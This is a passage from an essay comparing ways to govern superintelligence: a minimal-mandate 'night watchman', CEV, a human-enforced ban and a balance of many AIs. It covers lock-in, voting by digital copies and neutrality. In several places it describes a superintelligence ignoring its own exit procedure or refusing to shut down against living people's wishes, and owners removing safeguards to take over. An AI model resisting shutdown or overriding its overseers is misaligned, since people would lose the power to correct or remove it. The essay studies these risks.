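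Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that a pause would make people worse at thinking. Companies and armies that misunderstand the world lose money and battles, but a bad moral argument can stay popular for centuries. Without economic growth, people could get richer mainly at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to claim a bigger share. Larks admits that the long reflection doesn't clearly forbid growth. Neyman's watchman would allow trade and invention, so much of the pressure to understand the world correctly would remain, and few people would want to keep wars to preserve the rest.

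Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, has a more basic doubt about whether humans are fit to do the reflecting. He lists flaws that more time alone would not fix. People are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are, they care a great deal about status but rarely admit it, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He therefore doubts Ord's suggestion that humanity can make itself secure first and reflect afterwards. Even people safe from every outside danger might end the reflection early out of overconfidence, or settle on a mistake they could never undo.

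Ord still thinks we should deal with the urgent dangers first. He expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them, and he is encouraged by the moral progress of the last three thousand years, which happened without any formal plan. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, however, rejects past moral progress as a reason to expect that people will come to agree on promoting what is best. Dai also draws hope from past progress, but only if nobody gets the power to derail it permanently, and a night watchman would have that power from its first day.

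### The people who grow up under the watchman

By the end of a 200-year mandate, about eight generations would have been born under it. If people still died at the usual ages, nobody making the final decision would remember life before the mandate. Because Goertzel's AI Nanny would help to abolish involuntary death, many of the people who launched it might still be alive to take part in the decision, with two centuries of savings and influence, alongside descendants who never agreed to it.

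The makeup of the population would change even if the watchman left families alone. Suppose 1% of the world's 8 billion people belong to a religion whose membership grows by 2% a year, entirely through large families, while the rest of the population stays the same size. After 200 years, the religion would have about 4.2 billion members, or 35% of humanity. If the watchman allowed this, it would leave much of the decision to whoever had the most children. To prevent it, the watchman would have to control births. In a passage that Larks quotes, MacAskill considers laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could conquer the others. Larks points out that such a law might force the United States to stop immigration at once, which would undermine another of MacAskill's suggestions, to learn which societies are better by seeing where people move.

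What schools teach about the watchman would matter just as much. Neyman leaves domestic affairs to national governments, so Arden could teach its children that the watchman saved the world while Belmar taught that it was a foreign occupier. Those lessons would partly shape how people in each country vote two generations later. To correct the textbooks, the watchman would have to control what children are taught about it.

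Neyman expects people to settle the great questions with the help of AI advisers much cleverer than he is. MacAskill told Wiblin that people will probably hand over more of their decisions to such advisers as they come to trust them, and that many will be happy to be guided because they have no strong views. Yet a handful of people in a few companies currently decide how AI advisers behave. Lukas Gloor, a researcher who commented on Larks's essay, noted that even an assistant designed to be neutral has to choose its wording, and that the order in which people meet new ideas can change what they come to believe. Two honest advisers could therefore lead the same person to opposite conclusions.

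Deliberate persuasion would be worse. One of Neyman's readers imagined an American superintelligence ordered to disrupt Chinese culture, or a Chinese one ordered to disrupt American culture. The watchman could prevent this, but the reader thought it would be hard to tell legitimate from illegitimate influence, and that a small mistake might itself lock something in. If the watchman blocked all foreign persuasion, it would protect every government's control over what its people believe.

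Gloor suggests that people often form strong moral commitments out of desperation at the state of the world, and that a safe and prosperous period of reflection would remove that desperation. He doesn't say whether this would make their values better or worse. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker 2020) raises a related worry, that moral philosophy may need to take place in the middle of real life.

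Finally, people would come to depend on the watchman. Countries that had relied on it for a century might have no armies and no experience of making peace by themselves, so they might reasonably vote to keep it even if they wished their ancestors had never built it. Drafters could reduce this dependence by scheduling rehearsals, such as a year in which human inspectors do the watchman's job in one region while it stands by. But with a superintelligence standing by, people would learn little about how countries would behave once it was gone.

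### Who counts as humanity?

Under Neyman's rule, the five major powers decide. Each has one vote, even if it governs half of the world's people, and people who live outside all five have no vote. A referendum would treat individuals more equally, but the largest populations could then end the watchman's protection of small countries that depend on it. Requiring both kinds of approval would protect more people but make the exit even harder.

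A referendum also needs a list of voters. If only people alive at the start could vote, the decision would eventually belong to a few very old people, or to nobody. If everyone alive at the end could vote, birth rates would influence the result. MacAskill once mentioned dividing the universe equally among the 10 billion people alive at some date, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade, though he wasn't sure it was the best method. A child born the day after that date would get no share.

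Digital people make the list of voters much harder to write. Goertzel hopes to exist after the nanny as several copies, some much as he is now and others merging with powerful AI minds, and it isn't obvious how many votes he should get. Suppose 8 billion people vote on whether to retire the watchman and 45% are in favour, so the motion loses by 4.4 billion to 3.6 billion. If one supporter could add a billion voting copies of himself beforehand, it would pass by 4.6 billion to 4.4 billion. Giving each original person one vote, however many copies there were, would prevent this. But two copies that had lived apart for a century might have different friends, jobs and opinions, and it would be hard to justify giving only one of them the vote.

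AIs that were never human might also have a claim to share control. If they are conscious and make up most of the population, a handover to humans alone would leave a minority ruling the majority. But if they can vote, whoever designs their values can determine the outcome of the vote. The founders could leave this question to later generations, but they would still have to say which people or machines get to answer it.

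### Which options to keep open

The usual answer to all these difficulties is to keep as many options open as possible, but drafters would still have to say which options deserve protection. A watchman exists to close some of them, such as starting a nuclear war, and nobody wants to preserve every choice humanity could make.

The drafters would also have to say when an option has closed. One reader of Hanson's argument suggested that people could make changes during the reflection as long as they could in principle reverse them. Someone replied that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if reversing it can take unlimited resources. A dead language can come back if enough people learn it from recordings, although its last native speakers would probably say that something had been lost for good. To limit the resources that a reversal may take, the drafters would have to decide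 how much the language is worth.

Gloor criticised the common argument that preventing extinction keeps options open by letting later generations decide not to settle space if they conclude that it would cause too much suffering. He pointed out that this option is valuable only if thoughtful and compassionate people are in charge later, and in that case most bad futures have already been avoided. To protect the option of a gentler future, a watchman might therefore have to influence who gains power in the meantime, but Neyman asks it to do that only in extreme cases such as a permanent dictatorship.

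It also matters whose options they are. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. On that timescale, humanity would lose very little by postponing Ada's greater mind for a century. But unless somebody had cured ageing, Ada would be dead by then and the choice would belong to other people.

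## Neutrality by degree: the minimal mandate compared with its alternatives

A defender of the minimal mandate can admit that it contains value judgements at every stage, from the choice of baseline to the terms of the handover, and still argue that other plans for superintelligence contain more. If neutrality comes in degrees, people should compare the mandate with its realistic alternatives instead of with perfect neutrality.

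### Can a state be nearly neutral?

Political philosophers have long argued about neutrality in ordinary states. Rawls wanted people with deeply different worldviews to be able to share institutions for generations. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support a ban on engineered plagues because life is sacred, and a utilitarian because plagues cause suffering.

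Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a deal that each side accepts only out of self-interest. He thought such a deal could not be stable because it depends on lucky circumstances. Neyman's treaty would probably start as a modus vivendi, since the United States and China would sign it mainly for fear of losing the race. Such a deal ordinarily collapses when one side grows strong enough to break it. But a superintelligence could keep enforcing the treaty long after both sides had stopped believing in it, so the danger would be lock-in rather than instability.

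The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that states could be neutral. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends Raz's arguments. In one example, which Raz took from Alan Montefiore, two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that neutrality can be unfair. A watchman that ignored a trade war between Arden and Belmar would be in much the same position as the father.

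Raz's other example is Uruguay, which had no trade with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could supply something useful that only one of them lacked. Selling it would help that country, but if failing to help counts as hindering, then refusing to sell isn't neutral either. Whether refusing is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz held that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for choosing between them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the two countries already have rational expectations about who will supply them, and that these settle which baseline to use. Iwasa answers that rational people with different assumptions will expect different things. Their expectations of a superintelligence would be especially likely to differ, since nobody has lived under one.

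Iwasa also gives a numerical example in which one person wants −4 units of a good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, that policy favours the newcomer, and no number is equally far from all three. The state could get close to neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which misses their wishes by 1,004, 994 and 999, but nobody wants that. The example is artificial, but it shows that a policy can be nearly neutral by being nearly useless to everyone, which is a real problem with neutrality by degree. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which would let a virus kill the whole human race, is even-handed in roughly this way.

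Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, but Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The two claims are compatible. A state can help rival groups more or less equally once somebody has fixed a baseline, but Raz thinks there is no neutral way to choose one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Raz also opposed strict neutrality because he feared it would endanger much of the culture people cherish, since valuable ways of life need political support. The entry describes a narrower principle that people who share his outlook could accept, under which a state should be neutral between ideals only if reason can't rank them. A superintelligence following that principle would have to work out which ideals reason can rank, which is far from a minimal task. But someone who agrees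 with Raz need not oppose a night watchman, because national governments could still fund cultural institutions such as opera houses.

Other critics point out that neutrality rests on values such as equality or autonomy. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, suggests that liberals should perhaps admit that their neutrality is superficial compared with those deeper commitments. This objection is less damaging to Patten's defence than to most, because he never claims that neutrality has neutral foundations. For example, he considers a city fire service neutral when it protects a synagogue just as it protects every other group's buildings, because nearly everyone values the service, whatever else they value. A watchman that stops engineered plagues resembles the fire service, but its ban on rival minds still singles out Ada.

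According to Patten, how easily weightier reasons can override neutrality depends partly on whether the state could achieve its goal while staying neutral. The case for stopping Ada is therefore weaker if another arrangement could keep everyone just as safe while restricting her less.

### From chatbots to a singleton

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't make a chatbot fully neutral but can come closer to it. They note that even a moderate opinion is a political position, and that saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. They propose eight techniques and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users. None does well on all five. Refusing to answer, for example, is safe, clear and fair, but it isn't useful and takes control away from the user.

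They also tested existing models. When asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took sides in about 21% of its answers. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement. But a gap this large suggests that some chatbots are more neutral than others.

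Some of the techniques would suit a singleton. Developers can make a chatbot give users in every country the same answer, and founders could require a watchman to respond to any invasion in the same way, regardless of the invader. An exception for Taiwan would break that rule. Founders could also publish the watchman's instructions, as developers can publish what they know about a model's leanings. However, Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased model can still influence people who know about the bias. Similarly, Ada could read the whole mandate and still not be allowed to build her machine.

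Other techniques for making chatbots neutral don't transfer to a watchman. A chatbot can describe several opinions about a disputed border, but a watchman has to stop troops from crossing it or let them cross. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the user can ask someone else, whereas nobody else could stop the troops. Stating only facts can also favour one side. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replies only that the current share is 30% may appear to endorse that figure, much as a watchman that protects today's borders appears to endorse them.

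A singleton is the only decisive power in its world, so it completely rules out the technique that Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity. In this technique, many biased systems exist side by side, as newspapers do, and people compare them or choose the one they prefer. The researchers admit that this can spread misinformation and confuse people, but it doesn't require any single system to be neutral.

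### Three measures

Without an agreed neutral point, people can still compare arrangements by asking how many moral views could accept each one. This turns Rawls's idea into a measure, but nobody knows how to count moral views. Christianity might count as one view or several hundred. Counting followers instead would favour large groups, and an arrangement that suited 95% of people and ruined the other 5% would score very well. People may also accept an arrangement only because they fear something worse.

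Reversibility is another useful measure, because people of almost any outlook might discover that they had made a mistake. But an arrangement that well-meaning people can easily undo is also easy for a would-be conqueror to undo. Some choices are also reversible in only one direction. People can decide against building a superintelligence and still build one later, but they may be unable to get rid of one once it exists.

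The number of questions an arrangement settles in advance also matters, because the rest are left to the people who will live with the answers. But some questions matter much more than others. The Gatekeeper settles only whether anyone may build a second superintelligence, and that could matter more than everything in a long treaty. Leaving a question open, such as who owns the asteroids, can also settle it in practice in favour of whoever gets there first.

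### The minimal mandate

Neyman's version does fairly well on acceptance. People of nearly every outlook have reason to want protection from genocide and engineered plagues, and the watchman would leave religion, schools and most economic policy to national governments. Iwasa objects that minimising a state's duties isn't neutral, because it favours libertarians. This objection applies only partly to the watchman. A socialist government could still redistribute wealth at home. But a poor country that thought rich countries owed it a share of their wealth would get peace without payment, and the peace would protect the rich countries.

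The mandate settles few questions about how individuals should live and many more about power between countries, including what counts as extortion and who may claim space. It does worst on reversibility. The founders can write an exit procedure, but nobody could enforce it against a superintelligence that had stopped following it.

The best argument for a minimal-mandate superintelligence is that it would stop both wars and rival superintelligences without anyone having to work out what the best future is. The main drawback is that people would have to trust one machine from its first day, and would be living under domination even if that trust was justified.

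### CEV and the rule about saying no

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper included a rule that would have made CEV cautious, although CEV looks much more ambitious than the minimal mandate. The AI would measure how strongly people's extrapolated wishes agreed, weighing the strength and clarity of each preference as well as the number of people who held it. A weak and confused preference among 60% of people might therefore lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen.

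Suppose we divide the possible futures into 1,000 equal groups. Preventing one leaves 999 open, but steering humanity into one closes the other 999. Steering overrides far more of what people might have chosen, so it makes sense to require more agreement for it.

The rule also allows for the possibility that the AI has misread what people would want. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity had not yet decided, the AI would leave the options open and wait. In a similar example from Arbital, the AI would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

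An AI that followed these rules might adopt something close to a minimal mandate. Its list of forbidden disasters would have a better claim to represent humanity than a list negotiated by diplomats, because it would reflect everyone's extrapolated wishes. But the list might not be short. Yudkowsky imagined that CEV would choose a small set of background rules for the world. One existing rule, he said, is that people age and die, and he would prefer the opposite. A mandate that abolished ageing would be closer to Goertzel's nanny than to Neyman's watchman.

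Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky took back part of the proposal. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He therefore made the rule about preventing and steering optional, to be adopted or rejected according to people's extrapolated wishes. So CEV might produce a minimal mandate, but nothing guarantees it. If those wishes strongly favoured one way of life, CEV could impose it.

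In principle, many people could accept CEV, since it would take everyone's wishes into account and its designers would decide very little themselves. It would appeal less to someone who thinks moral authority comes from scripture rather than from a prediction of what people would want. CEV is also reversible in an unusual sense, because the AI would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. But living people who hated the result couldn't make the AI do either if it predicted that wiser versions of them would approve.

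Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it. A veto could protect humanity from a disaster, but he saw that it could also block moral progress. If Americans in 1800 had been able to see the year 2000, many would have been horrified by the federal abolition of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage.

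A badly chosen baseline could also ruin CEV. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one method of combining people's wishes. Under this method, if people can't agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100, and all other dictators would choose heaven, then the rest of humanity can expect a failure to agree to be worth

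0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would be better off giving the sadists every resource in the universe in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject that baseline. He added that people who couldn't reliably spot such errors, possibly including himself, weren't smart enough to carry out CEV. The difficulty of getting it right is CEV's main drawback. It has perhaps the fairest aim of the four options, but nobody knows how to build it, and a small mistake in the mathematics could be worse than extinction.

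### A ban enforced by humans

The simplest alternative is not to build a superintelligence yet. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on development until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The signatories range from Steve Bannon on the American right to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the pope (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

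This is some of the best evidence for an overlapping consensus on any of the four options. Bengio and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore signed the same sentence for different reasons. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design AIs that can't harm people, while Moore considers it immoral to create superintelligent machines. In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But his figure seems to come from the reported finding that only 5% support unregulated development, and someone can want both regulation and a race. The poll also doesn't measure opinion outside the United States.

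A ban does very well on reversibility. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that humanity can afford to wait, because nearly everyone will still get the benefits if a safe method turns up later, whereas a rushed attempt could kill us all. Until then, it recommends "tool" AI, meaning systems that are not highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. It admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. People who died in the meantime would miss the benefits.

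A ban also settles relatively little in advance, although its two exit conditions are vague. If most Indians were ready to go ahead and most Americans weren't, somebody would have to decide whether that counted as strong public support. A ban also would not stop wars or protect weak countries, so it would leave the strong with the advantages they have now.

The main difficulty with a ban is enforcing it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, thought that only a powerful global government could make a ban work. An international agency might be able to enforce one, but it would need the right to use force, possibly including cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons, and would amount to a world government for AI. They suggested controlling scarce resources such as chip factories, which then numbered about 200 worldwide, but warned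 that people might already own enough computers to build a dangerous AI.

A strict ban could therefore come to resemble a night watchman, but with human inspectors. They are easier to overthrow than a superintelligence, which makes the arrangement more reversible, but they are also easier to bribe and may have ambitions of their own. When Turchin and colleagues wrote, few people were arguing for a global ban. The statement has changed that, but governments would still have to agree on who does the inspecting.

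A slowdown requires less. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 could still work despite some cheating, provided the cheaters didn't get far ahead. But it only postpones the choice, and by 2040 people would need a better idea of what to build.

### A balance among many AIs

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, rejects the search for one good master. It argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines and institutions that ask one another to do things. Civilisation has no overall goal, but its voluntary exchanges tend to make some people better off without harming others, because people join in only when they expect to benefit. The paper favours strengthening this process over replacing it with a machine that has a fixed idea of what is good.

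Their case against a single superintelligence runs as follows.

1. A plan to give the first superintelligence a good goal assumes that humans can control what it does.
2. If humans have that much control, they can also prevent it from taking over the world.
3. They could then release many such AIs, serving different people, with none able to dominate the others.
4. Such a balance would not require anyone to solve moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years.
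5. So humans should use their control to create a balance, not a ruler.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. A laboratory that can control its own machine may not be able to control what others do with theirs. If one of a hundred owners removes the limits and pulls ahead, the balance could end in the takeover it was meant to prevent.

If the balance held, it would be widely acceptable and would settle few questions in advance. Ada and Tomas could each have an AI that served their own aims, and people could leave a bad system for a better one. It would also preserve the outside checks that Bostrom warned would be missing under a bad singleton. He noted that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies to reduce this danger, but those societies would depend on the singleton's continued goodwill.

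The main drawback is the risk of war. Peterson and colleagues want to defend against advanced weapons with many devices that watch the world and one another. They would publish the designs and have all sides switch the system on together. But one side might be ready early and attack before the others could defend themselves. Even if nobody wanted a war, each side might strike first because it feared that another would. Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer" to this problem, which Neyman's watchman is supposed to solve.

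If the defence did work, it would have an effective monopoly of force and would use it to ensure that people dealt with one another voluntarily, much like a night watchman. Bostrom even counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code as a kind of singleton. The defence would have a real advantage over a single machine, because an attacker would have to corrupt many independent devices. But the devices would still need a definition of "voluntary". If that definition assumed today's property rights, Hale's objection that those rights are themselves coercive would apply.

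Inequality would be a problem even without violence. Peterson and colleagues accept that human work may lose nearly all its economic value, leaving most of the gains to people who own capital. They suggest gradually giving out permanent, tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. This might keep everyone fed, but it would settle one of the questions that Neyman wants to leave for later. Spreading power also conflicts with keeping people safe. As Keep The Future Human points out, once developers release a model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards.

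### Which comes closest?

| Option | How many moral views could accept it | How reversible it is | What it settles in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal mandate | Many, but not those opposed to any superintelligence | Hardly at all if the machine resists | Mostly questions of power between countries |
| CEV | Many, if they trust a prediction of their own wishes | Only if the AI predicts that people would want to reverse it | Little by its designers, but possibly everything by the AI |
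| Human-enforced ban | Many, but not would-be builders or some of the sick | Easily, until someone breaks it | That nobody may build a superintelligence yet |
| Balance of AIs | Many, if they trust their neighbours' AIs | Easily for one system, but not after a war or takeover | Starting shares of wealth and what counts as voluntary |

On these measures, a human-enforced ban comes closer to neutrality than the minimal mandate. Both would stop Ada, but the ban would not force people who object to superintelligence to live under one, and it would be easier to lift. The case for the mandate therefore depends on its being safer than a ban. Neyman's argument is most persuasive if rival countries are already close to superintelligence and neither trusts the other to stop. If they could keep a ban for another 20 years, it would be hard to justify giving one machine that much power now.

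The order in which people try these options also matters. A ban could come first and give researchers time to work on the other three. Once a night watchman was running, people could return to a ban only if the watchman switched itself off.
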